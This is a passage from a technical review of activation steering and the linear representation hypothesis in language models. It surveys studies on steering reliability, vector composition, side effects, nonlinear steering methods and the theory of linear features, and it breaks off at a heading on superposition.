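The second prediction has the clearest evidence against it. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026), Tan and colleagues found that the vector moved behaviour in the wrong direction on 30% to 50% of inputs. According to Braun's summary of the same study, part of the variation came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Braun also reports that behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other, and that vectors had weaker effects when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt.

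If the effect were $\alpha\,(w \cdot Tv)$ on every input, it would have the same sign on every input. But the intermediate layers need not be the reason the sign varies, because the final norm alone can cause this. Suppose the final stream has two coordinates, the logit difference is the first coordinate after RMS norm, and steering adds exactly $(1, 3)$ to the final stream. A stream of $(0, 4)$ becomes $(1, 7)$, and the logit difference rises from 0 to 0.20. A stream of $(4, 0)$ becomes $(5, 3)$, and the logit difference falls from 1.41 to 1.21, because the vector's second coordinate makes the norm grow proportionally more than the stream's first coordinate does.

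Braun asked why some behaviours are easier to steer than others, using 36 of the datasets that Tan and colleagues studied. Each dataset covers one behaviour, such as a preference for immediate rewards or a willingness to manipulate people. Braun built each steering vector from 250 pairs, tested it on 500 new prompts, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two answers.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. The first is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the differences $a_i^+ - a_i^-$ and their mean, $v$. For example, differences of $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ average to $(3, 0)$, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to that average. Differences of $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ average to $(1, 0)$, but each has a similarity of only 0.32, so the average describes neither well. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering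 effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate when projected onto the line through their means. Braun measured this as the distance between the two means divided by the typical spread around them:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

For the easiest behaviours, the two groups did not overlap at all. For the hardest, they overlapped heavily.

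Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would also appear if the training pairs for some behaviours differed in several ways, each represented linearly. Braun also found that vectors made from seven kinds of training prompt pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, so a vector's success does not show that it is the only direction for a behaviour.

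Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, doubt that separation predicts steering success in general, citing later work in which it didn't consistently predict success. They also found steering less stable than linear theory suggests. Their explanation still assumes that concepts are directions, but allows the directions to overlap, since a $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. For each input, they define an axis from its activation to an activation expressing the target concept. A general-purpose steering vector always deviates somewhat from this axis. Whether the deviation helps or hinders steering depends on the mix of other concepts in the input, which can't be determined from the axis.

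A test of this account used 100 concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. Shrinking the off-axis part of the vector made the concept appear only at higher doses but kept the text coherent for longer. In one layer of Gemma, inputs with similar axes were no more alike than other inputs in the dose at which the concept first appeared (a correlation of −0.034).

Overlapping directions cannot fully explain why the effect of steering varies across inputs. If the vector's effect propagates linearly, it adds the same amount to the logit difference on every input, however many directions overlap. Some of the variation may come from how the effect is measured, because an input that already almost expresses the concept needs less of the vector even if all inputs respond equally. The remaining variation must come from a nonlinear response.

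Azizi and colleagues looked for the parts of a CAA vector that interfere with steering. They used the negative log probability of a target token as a loss and computed its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector. These derivatives were far larger along a few "sharp" directions than along the rest. The vector's component along the sharp directions, its sharp part, made up only 1% to 5% of its squared length. But for sentiment, sycophancy and toxicity in three models, steering with the sharp part alone left 53% to 100% of inputs favouring the opposite token, though this figure may include inputs that already favoured it without steering. Subtracting the sharp part from the full vector gave better results than ordinary CAA in all 25 comparisons on generated text.

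The negative log probability is a curved function of the logits, so its second derivative in $v$ can be large even when the logits are exactly linear in $v$. A large second derivative is therefore not by itself evidence against linear propagation. Azizi and colleagues separate this contribution from that of the network's curvature and say that the contribution from the log probability typically dominates. They attribute the wrong-way effects to erratic variation between inputs in the first derivatives of the logits, and this variation does contradict linear propagation.

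The effect of a style vector also depends on context. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Traits that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone or a step-by-step structure, were among the easiest to steer, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. The vectors came from answers to short general questions. Many became much weaker when applied to summaries and emails, but the one for tweet style became stronger.

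Steering methods may also fail to transfer between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. A function vector, the closest of the three to CAA, is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding it to the residual stream should make the model perform the task without examples. The task vector method instead replaces the stream at one position with its value from a prompt that contains examples. The performance of both methods varied widely, and many models showed no improvement.

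The third method, DoLa, compares the final prediction with a logit lens reading from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the rate of correct first choices in two of ten models, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers became likely at the same layer, so a comparison with earlier layers could do little to separate them. Because DoLa adds no vector, these results are evidence against one use of the logit lens rather than against linear intervention.

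### Adding two vectors

To test the third prediction, we would measure the effect of each vector separately, then check whether applying both produces the sum of those effects. Most studies use a more practical test, checking whether both behaviours appear in the text. Two vectors can fail that test even if their effects add exactly.

*ORBIT* (2026) reports that, in one layer, the vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine similarity of 0.46, while those for "concise" and "expert" had a similarity of −0.45. If each vector is scaled to length 1 and the model's response for a trait is the projection of the summed vectors onto that trait's direction, adding "empathetic" to "casual" raises the casual response from 1 to 1.46, and adding "expert" to "concise" lowers the concise response from 1 to 0.55. The vectors therefore interfere even though the assumed response is linear. The paper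 also notes that the vectors differ in length, so the longest can dominate a plain sum.

Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of combining style vectors, including making them orthogonal first and adding them at different layers. With all four, the traits became significantly weaker as the number of vectors increased. Since orthogonal vectors had the same problem, overlap between the vectors is not the only cause.

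Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They tested several combinations of vectors in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, including one for output language with one for conciseness. The language vector worked best in earlier layers and the conciseness vector in middle ones. When they added each vector at its own best layer, the models generally responded to both, though less reliably where the two vectors were further from orthogonal. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about vaccines very briefly in German, but with grammatical errors.

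The two studies steer different traits and differ in how widely they search for the right layer. Language and length are also easy to satisfy together, whereas two styles may call for different words in the same place. Neither study compares the vectors' joint effect on the logits with the sum of their separate effects, so additivity remains largely untested.

### Effects on other behaviour

The fourth prediction holds only roughly, and only for small steering strengths. Braun reports that CAA with a strength of 1 or −1 lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by a couple of percentage points. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, the coherence and relevance of the text fell steadily as the strength increased and approached zero at the highest strengths.

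Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how this damage begins. In their simplified model, the average prediction loss rises by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{Var}}$ measures how unevenly the vector changes the logits of the tokens that the model considers likely. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$, because they assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly, so its loss is already at a minimum. Doubling a small dose therefore doubles the effect on the logits but quadruples the damage. On a million tokens of web text, every model they tested had a U-shaped loss curve around zero that flattened at large doses. Some damage is thus unavoidable even when the logits respond linearly.

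Since any direction can have a large effect at a high enough dose, a fair comparison between directions holds the side effects constant. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does this for a family of 14 directions that range from the difference of means, $\Delta\mu$, to the weights of a probe. Suppose that behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along $\Delta\mu$. If $a_w$ is the strength at which direction $w$ reaches the permitted side effect, the steering effects $S$ should satisfy

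$$\frac{S(w)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_w}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w, \Delta\mu)$$

In six cases, the correlation between predicted and measured effects across the 14 directions was 0.91 to 1.00, although the formula underestimated the effect in two places. The probe weights steered poorly. Their cosine similarity to $\Delta\mu$ was 0.25 to 0.46, and side effects limited the push along them to 1.3 to 1.5 times the push along $\Delta\mu$, so their predicted effect is at most about 0.7 times that of $\Delta\mu$. Linear reasoning therefore works well here for comparing the average effects of directions, although it fails for individual inputs.

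### Comparing ways to edit

Adding a steering vector is one of several ways to edit activations with linear algebra. Bhalla and colleagues put the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and linear probes into a common form, in which each method turns an activation into a list of interpretable features. They then increase one feature and translate the list back into an activation. For the logit lens, the features are the logits of the vocabulary tokens, and an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix turns them back into an activation. For probes and ordinary steering vectors, they add a multiple of the vector to the activation.

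The experiments tested these edits on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each edit was meant to make the model mention one of ten topics, such as coffee, chess or San Francisco, in response to open-ended prompts. The comparison held the size of the edit fixed across methods and measured how often the topic appeared and how coherent the text was.

The logit lens generally did best, and both lenses outperformed sparse autoencoders and probes. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes and steering vectors had picked up accidental correlations in their training data, and that the labels of sparse autoencoder features were often wrong. The task also favours the lenses, because their features are tokens and each topic is a specific word or phrase, whereas a behaviour such as sycophancy has no single corresponding token.

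All the edits tended to make the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, reached similar conclusions, according to Bhalla and colleagues. Da Silva and colleagues cite it as showing that sparse autoencoders steer less effectively than prompting. These results are useful for choosing a method but provide little evidence for or against linearity. A prompt can change many activations at every layer, so it could beat a single added vector even in a network where every feature was a direction.

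### Nonlinear steering

If no single vector suits every activation, the edit can depend on the activation. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, does this by transforming the activation, editing it there, and transforming it back:

$$x' = f^{-1}\big(f(x) + \alpha e_1\big)$$

Here $f$ is an invertible neural network and $e_1$ is a step of 1 along its first output coordinate. If $f$ is a matrix, the formula reduces to adding a fixed vector. A nonlinear example is $f(a, b) = (a,\ b - a^2)$, with inverse $f^{-1}(a, b) = (a,\ b + a^2)$ and a dose of 1.

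| Activation $x$ | $f(x)$ | After the edit | Transformed back | Change to $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(2, 4)$ | $(1, 3)$ |

Both edits stay on the curve $b = a^2$. Adding $(1, 1)$ to the second activation would give $(2, 2)$, which is off the curve. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead steers text-to-image models by learning the path that a concept follows through activation space and moving the activation along it. If the path is straight, this is the same as adding a fixed vector.

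Such nonlinear steering methods can succeed even if no feature is curved. Near any given activation, a suitable $f$ can reproduce any smooth rule that assigns each activation its own direction of change. So if a nonlinear edit works better than a fixed vector, the best edit depends on the activation, but this may be because the feature lies on a curve, because later layers respond nonlinearly to a straight feature, or because inputs need different amounts of the same vector.

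In Kim's only experiment, on refusal, the nonlinear method did about as well as established linear methods with a far smaller total change to the activations. A linear $f$ trained in the same way did much worse, but this may reflect the training procedure, because the established methods also use straight directions and did much better.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler transformation. Polynomial kernel principal component analysis describes each activation by a small number of coordinates, which can include squares, cubes and products of the original coordinates. The method adds the difference of means in the new coordinates, approximately reverses the transformation, and then restores the part of the activation that the new coordinates left out. The paper compares this method with ordinary difference-of-means steering on two small models. The table's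 first four rows give the increase in the probability of the matching answer in percentage points, and the other four give the increase in a judge model's score out of 100.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, Curveball | Phi 3.5 mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
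| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball beat linear steering in ten of the 16 comparisons, lost in five and tied in one. Its advantage was clearest on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended text from Llama, linear steering was better for three of the four traits, and by a wide margin for humour and rudeness.

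To show that activation space is curved, Raval and colleagues trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and expand them again. For random pairs of activations, they divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates. They treat ratios far from 1 as evidence against a linear geometry. But a flat surface can also produce such ratios, because the two distances can use different scales. If the expansion step tripled every coordinate, the surface would be flat and the ratio would be 3 for every pair. If it stretched some directions more than others, the surface would still be flat, but the ratio would vary between pairs.

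A test on artificial data gives more convincing evidence of what the method can do. With points on patches of a sphere, the two methods performed similarly when the sphere was nearly flat, and Curveball stayed closer to the data when it was strongly curved. The test doesn't show whether language models resemble the curved case. For the data on accepting correction, Raval and colleagues grouped the activations into clusters and computed an ordinary steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in quite different directions from the overall one. The size of Curveball's edits also varied from one activation to another. A linear method could account for both kinds of variation by using a separate vector for each cluster and adjusting its length for each input, as Finlayson and colleagues did with some success. Raval and colleagues mainly compared Curveball with one vector of fixed length, so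 their gains are better evidence that inputs need different edits than that the features are curved.

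## The linear representation hypothesis and the theory behind it

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" (LRH) predates language models. Lee and colleagues found it in a 1976 psychology paper on whether people picture numbers along a line, and in only four other papers up to the end of 2022. The 2022 Anthropic paper *Toy Models of Superposition* popularised it, and 612 papers had used it by December 2025. In the 2023 talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and described soon switching from asking whether it was true to working out what it meant.

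### The strong and weak forms

The distinction between the strong form of the hypothesis (all features) and the weak form (some features) comes from a 2024 post by Lewis Smith, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith defines the strong form more loosely, as covering all or the vast majority of features.

A claim about all features is false if a network uses even one that no single direction captures. Researchers have found several, such as the days of the week, which some networks represent as a circle. Smith's claim is about the "vast majority" of features, so a few exceptions don't refute it. Refuting it would require counting a network's features, and researchers do not agree on what a feature is.

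The weak form, that some features are linear, is nearly impossible to refute. One good example establishes it, and no number of counterexamples can overturn it, because it doesn't specify which features are linear. It also supports few further conclusions. A gender direction for "king" and "queen" does not imply that there is one for gender bias in sentences about nurses, or that next year's models will have either. Yet most papers that cite the hypothesis rely on this form, according to Lee and colleagues.

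### Concepts as word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the best-known attempt to state the hypothesis precisely. They study the last step of a language model. Let $h(x)$ be the final stream for a context $x$, after normalisation, and let $w_y$ be the unembedding row for the word $y$. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h(x)\cdot w_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h(x)\cdot w_{y'})}$$

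Dividing the probabilities of two words cancels the denominator, so the log odds are linear in $h(x)$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = h(x)\cdot(w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}})$$

Park and colleagues define a concept by a set of counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male → female, the pairs include (king, queen) and (man, woman). Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English → French and English → Russian are not, because a word can't become French and Russian at once.

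The hypothesis then has three versions:

- Subspace: the offsets $w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}}$, $w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}}$ and so on are all positive multiples of one direction $g$.
- Measurement: the log odds of every pair equal $\alpha\,g\cdot h(x)$, where $\alpha > 0$ depends on the pair, so $g$ can serve as the weights of a linear probe.
- Intervention: adding a multiple of some vector $v$ to $h(x)$ changes the log odds for this concept and for no separable one.

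The measurement version follows from the subspace version by substitution. The intervention version requires the added vector $v$ to satisfy $g \cdot v > 0$, and $f \cdot v = 0$ for the direction $f$ of every separable concept. Suppose there are two dimensions, with $g = (1, 0)$ for male → female and $f = (1, 1)$ for English → French. Adding $g$ to the stream raises the log odds of female by $g \cdot g = 1$, but also raises those of French by $f \cdot g = 1$. Adding $v = (1, -1)$ raises the log odds of female by 1 and leaves those of French unchanged.

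To get from $g$ to $v$, Park and colleagues replace the dot product with what they call a causal inner product, $\langle a, b\rangle = a^{\top} M b$, where the matrix $M$ makes separable concepts orthogonal. In the example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g^{\top} M f = 0, \qquad M g = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = v$$

The same matrix therefore turns probe weights into a steering vector, which is how the causal inner product connects the three versions of the hypothesis. For a real model, Park and colleagues take $M$ to be the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. They derive this from the assumption that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French doesn't help predict its gender. They chose the simplest of the family of matrices that this assumption allows.

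They tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, most of them from the BATS analogy set. For 26 concepts, the offset between the words in each pair aligned with the average offset of the other pairs much better than the offsets of random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The French → Spanish direction, which they computed from word pairs alone, also separated French Wikipedia text from Spanish, while the male → female direction did not. When they added the male → female vector after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

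These results support the subspace version, on which the rest depends. The softmax makes the log odds of each pair linear in $h(x)$, but it does not make different pairs share a direction. The successful edit is weaker evidence than it looks, because no later layer processes the edited vector. It does not test linear intervention at the middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

The definition also leaves out many concepts that researchers want to study. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no natural pair of single words, and that one pair can fit several concepts, since "king" and "queen" are also playing cards. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to features without a natural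 opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal.

### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal too

Under the causal inner product, most pairs of the 27 concepts were close to orthogonal, as the theory predicts for separable concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this would happen regardless of the theory, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to orthogonal. The cosine similarity between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or about 0.016 for LLaMA-2 7B's 4,096 dimensions.

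Using the inverse covariance matrix adds to the effect, because it amounts to transforming the word vectors to make their coordinates uncorrelated. If there were at least as many dimensions as words, this could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal. The offset from word $a$ to word $b$ would then be orthogonal to the offset from $c$ to $d$ for any four different words, even if the pairs were meaningless. Real vocabularies have more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so the offsets are only approximately orthogonal.

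The critique repeated the tests from the 2025 paper with a category of random objects, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found much the same geometry. An untrained, random unembedding matrix also produced this geometry. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions.

Near-orthogonality is therefore very weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts. But the critique does not explain the shared directions, because random offsets would be nearly orthogonal instead of aligned. It also does not explain why related concepts in LLaMA-2, such as different verb forms, were not orthogonal.

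### Softmax and gradient descent

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why word pairs share a direction. In their simplified model of language, each word corresponds to one setting of a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

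Their simplest result assumes that the odds of female against male are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whichever word pair we use to measure them. For every such context $x$,

$$h(x)\cdot(w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}}) = h(x)\cdot(w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}})$$

The difference between the two offsets is then orthogonal to all these contexts, so the offsets are equal within the space that the contexts span. The assumption holds if concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they aren't. For example, "king" is more likely than "queen" in a history of medieval warfare, but probably not by the same factor as "man" is more likely than "woman".

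The main result drops this assumption and covers contexts that do determine the concept. In these contexts, one word of each pair has probability zero, so training drives the log odds towards infinity. Suppose the contexts that determine female and male have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and a word pair has the offset $(a, b)$. Training increases $a + b$ and makes $-a + b$ more negative. Under gradient descent, $a$ grows without limit and $b$ shrinks to zero from any starting values, so the offset of every pair turns towards $(1, 0)$.

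In simulations with three to seven concepts, offsets for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.971 to 0.997. Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 7B, using the same sentences in two languages. The average offset between French and Spanish contexts was most similar to related word directions, as predicted, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

The proof simplifies training by considering one concept at a time and giving each context its own free vector, as in a lookup table. A transformer has to compute all its context vectors with the same weights. The theorem therefore shows only that softmax training favours linear structure when the architecture imposes no constraints, which is weaker than Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that linear structure does not depend on the architecture. The argument also works best for concepts that the context fully determines,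 because the log odds grow without limit only in those cases.

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* presents a newer theory that predicts which features become linear. According to the theory, a network with limited dimensions preferentially keeps combinations of inputs that are both common in the data and useful for prediction, and linear probes can easily read these combinations. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that relations have better linear maps when their subjects and objects often appear together in the training data.

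*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem about different models that give the same next-token probabilities. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all of these models or in none. If the theorem applies, linear structure in the final layer is not specific to one training run.

### Overlapping features

A commenter on the forum post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* offers a different explanation, based on superposition. The commenter argues that interference between overlapping features would make nonlinear representations fragile, because the effect of that interference would depend on how strongly each feature was already present.

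If an overlapping feature adds 0.1 to a reading, a linear readout is wrong by 0.1 whatever the true value, while a readout that squares its input is wrong by 0.21 when the true value is 1 and by 0.61 when it is 3. But a readout with a threshold at 0.5 makes no error on a yes-or-no feature, since 0.1 still counts as absent and 1.1 as present. Some nonlinear readouts are therefore more robust than linear ones, and the activation plateaus suggest that real models use something similar. According to a reply in the same discussion, nonlinear storage can also greatly reduce interference between memorised items.

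The commenter had no proof and asked for help finding one. The argument supports at most the claim that models store features as directions, not the claim that they read them linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats these as separate hypotheses, with linear reading the stronger of the two.

The post lists a more troubling possibility, that networks look linear because we notice only their linear features. Some evidence supports this. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study by White and others in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. In Llama 2, however, the nonlinear probes for places and dates were only slightly better than linear ones. Both comparisons concern features that researchers already knew to look for.

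### Do linear readouts force linear subspaces?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture makes linear features necessary. According to their theorem, any feature the model decodes through a linear interface, such as the unembedding or an attention head's $W_O W_V$, must lie in the same subspace in every context.

The proof starts from a definition. A feature $f$ is "communicable" if some fixed weights $w_f$ recover it from the stream $x(c)$ in every context $c$:

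$$w_f \cdot x(c) = q(f(c))$$

where $q$ assigns a number to each value of the feature. Two contexts with the same value then have the same projection onto $w_f$, and can differ only in directions orthogonal to it. This is true, but it restates the assumption. If a feature is linearly decodable, there is a fixed direction along which we can decode it. The theorem does not explain why a network would make its features linearly decodable.

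The proof also has a gap in its claim that each activation splits uniquely into a relevant part, whose dot product with $w_f$ gives the feature, and a remainder orthogonal to $w_f$. With $w_f = (1, 0)$ and an activation of $(2, 3)$, the relevant part could be $(2, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ or $(2, 3)$. The split is unique only if the relevant part must also lie along $w_f$, and then the invariant subspace is just the line through $w_f$.

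The theorem does not cover features that the model reads through an MLP. In the earlier two-bit example, "exactly one" is not linearly decodable, but an MLP with two neurons computes it exactly from the bits $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a) = |a - b|$$

An attention head could even copy both bits to another position, where an MLP would combine them. The information would then pass through a linear interface without the feature being linearly decodable along the way. Every layer of a standard transformer has an MLP, so this exception could be very large.

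An experiment by Saurez and colleagues supports this limit. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear unembedding with an MLP. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded. The model could therefore make its answers linearly decodable, but the MLP did not require it to. They acknowledge that features the model uses through nonlinear gating, such as the choice of where to attend, may not follow the theorem.

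Their practical proposal does not depend on the proof. They suggest that a word's activation gives the direction for its concept, so the activation for "France" can help recognise "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Without any training, this method classified descriptions of five countries with 83% accuracy in Llama 3 8B and sentences expressing six emotions with 52%. In GPT-2 Small, accuracy on the countries was only 38%. These figures are for the best attention head in each model, so they may be too optimistic.

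### Theorems about the last layer, experiments in the middle

The theories of Park and Jiang and their colleagues apply only to the vector passed to the unembedding. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. Yet Lee and colleagues found that experiments usually report the most accurate probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers. In one study of a 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Meanwhile, several known nonlinear representations come from the last layer.

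The theory and the experiments may partly concern different features. The theorems cover properties of the next word, such as its gender or language. Most probing experiments look for properties of the text or of the model's behaviour, such as truthfulness, and prediction doesn't require the last layer to keep these if they don't affect the next word. Steering at the last layer is also limited, because an edit there changes one prediction directly but cannot affect computation in later layers or positions. Neither point explains why middle layers should represent features linearly, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

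They do offer a way to connect the definitions at any layer. If $x \cdot v$ measures a feature, adding $\alpha v$ changes the measurement by a predictable amount:

$$(x + \alpha v)\cdot v = x\cdot v + \alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$$

However, this is true of every vector, including a random one. It describes only our measurement immediately after the edit, not how the rest of the model responds.

### Claims about one model, layer, feature and dataset

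Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with many specific ones. For each, researchers would have to specify a model $M$, a location $\ell$ in it, a feature $f$ and a dataset $D$, and whether the claim is about how a representation is formed or how it is used.

For formation, the claim is that some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ predict the feature's value $y_f$ to within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$, on average over the dataset:

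$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\mathrm{loss}\big(W x^{\ell} + b,\; y_f\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The claim about use is that a specified edit to this representation changes the model's output in the way a change in the feature should. In Othello-GPT, for example, the feature "mine or yours" passes the formation test in the best layer with a 1% error tolerance, while "black or white" fails.

This makes the hypothesis testable and resolves some apparent contradictions. For example, a factuality probe can pass on ordinary questions and fail after a role-play conversation, because these are different datasets. However, a successful test supports only the narrow claim. The definition also doesn't replace controls. The reasoning-type probe of Sahoo and colleagues would pass the formation test on its own dataset, even though it may have detected only the format of the questions. The test for use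 is also weaker than linear intervention, because the edit doesn't have to be a fixed vector or have a proportional effect.

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested the claim that if a steering vector represents a concept, breaking it down into sparse autoencoder features should recover the feature for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. This is evidence that vectors can change behaviour without matching the features an autoencoder finds. But the test depends on the autoencoder having a correctly labelled feature for each concept, so the result doesn't refute linear representation in general.

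### Probes and steering vectors in new coordinates

Yao and colleagues ask what stays the same when we describe a representation in different coordinates. As explained earlier, when a matrix $A$ transforms the activations, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ but probe weights $w$ become $(A^{-1})^{\top}w$. We can see the consequences by doubling the first coordinate in the two-dimensional example:

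$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (A^{-1})^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation $h$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(6, 1)$ |
| Probe for gender, $g$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(\tfrac12, 0)$ |
| Probe for French, $f$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(\tfrac12, 1)$ |
| Steering vector for gender, $v$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(2, -1)$ |
| Gender reading, $g \cdot h$ | 3 | 3 |
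| Effect of adding $v$ on gender and French | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Effect of adding $g$ on gender and French | 1 and 1 | ¼ and ¼ |
| Cosine similarity of $g$ and $v$ | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The readings and the effect of the steering vector are the same in both columns, but the cosine similarity between the probe and the steering vector differs, and so does the effect of steering with the probe weights. In a real model, doubling one learned factor in the final norm and halving the matching column of the unembedding matrix would change $h(x)$ from one column's version to the other's without changing any of the model's outputs.

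The problem is less serious in the residual stream between layers. RMS norm divides by the length of the whole vector, so adjusting the neighbouring weights can generally undo only rotations and uniform rescaling, which preserve cosine similarities. Queries and keys are much less constrained. In ordinary attention, we can multiply all queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys without changing any attention score. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that angles between keys are not properties of what the model computes, and criticise a method that uses these angles to decide which tokens to drop from memory.

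Yao and colleagues also find cases where one study treats the same list of numbers as two kinds of object. In a 2024 study of refusal, Arditi and others added a difference-of-means vector to activations, where its length matters, and separately removed its direction from them, where its length does not matter. Removal also uses the vector in two roles, first as a probe to measure how far the activation extends along it and then as a displacement to subtract. Both edits worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that this does not by itself establish a single refusal direction.

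Yao and colleagues accept that we can report the geometry of a single trained model, since it has one set of coordinates, but say that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

The causal inner product avoids the coordinate problem. If we transform the unembedding rows along with everything else, their covariance matrix changes as needed for $Mg$ to become $Av$, so the recipe gives the same edit and the same angles in any coordinates. The orthogonality that Park and colleagues measured is therefore a property of the model's outputs, not of an arbitrary choice of coordinates. However, an untrained model also has much of this orthogonality.

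## Superposition, or more features than dimensions

A residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions, but text can surely involve far more people, places, topics and styles than that. If each of them has its own direction, the model must use superposition, which causes some interference between features.

### The toy-model experiment

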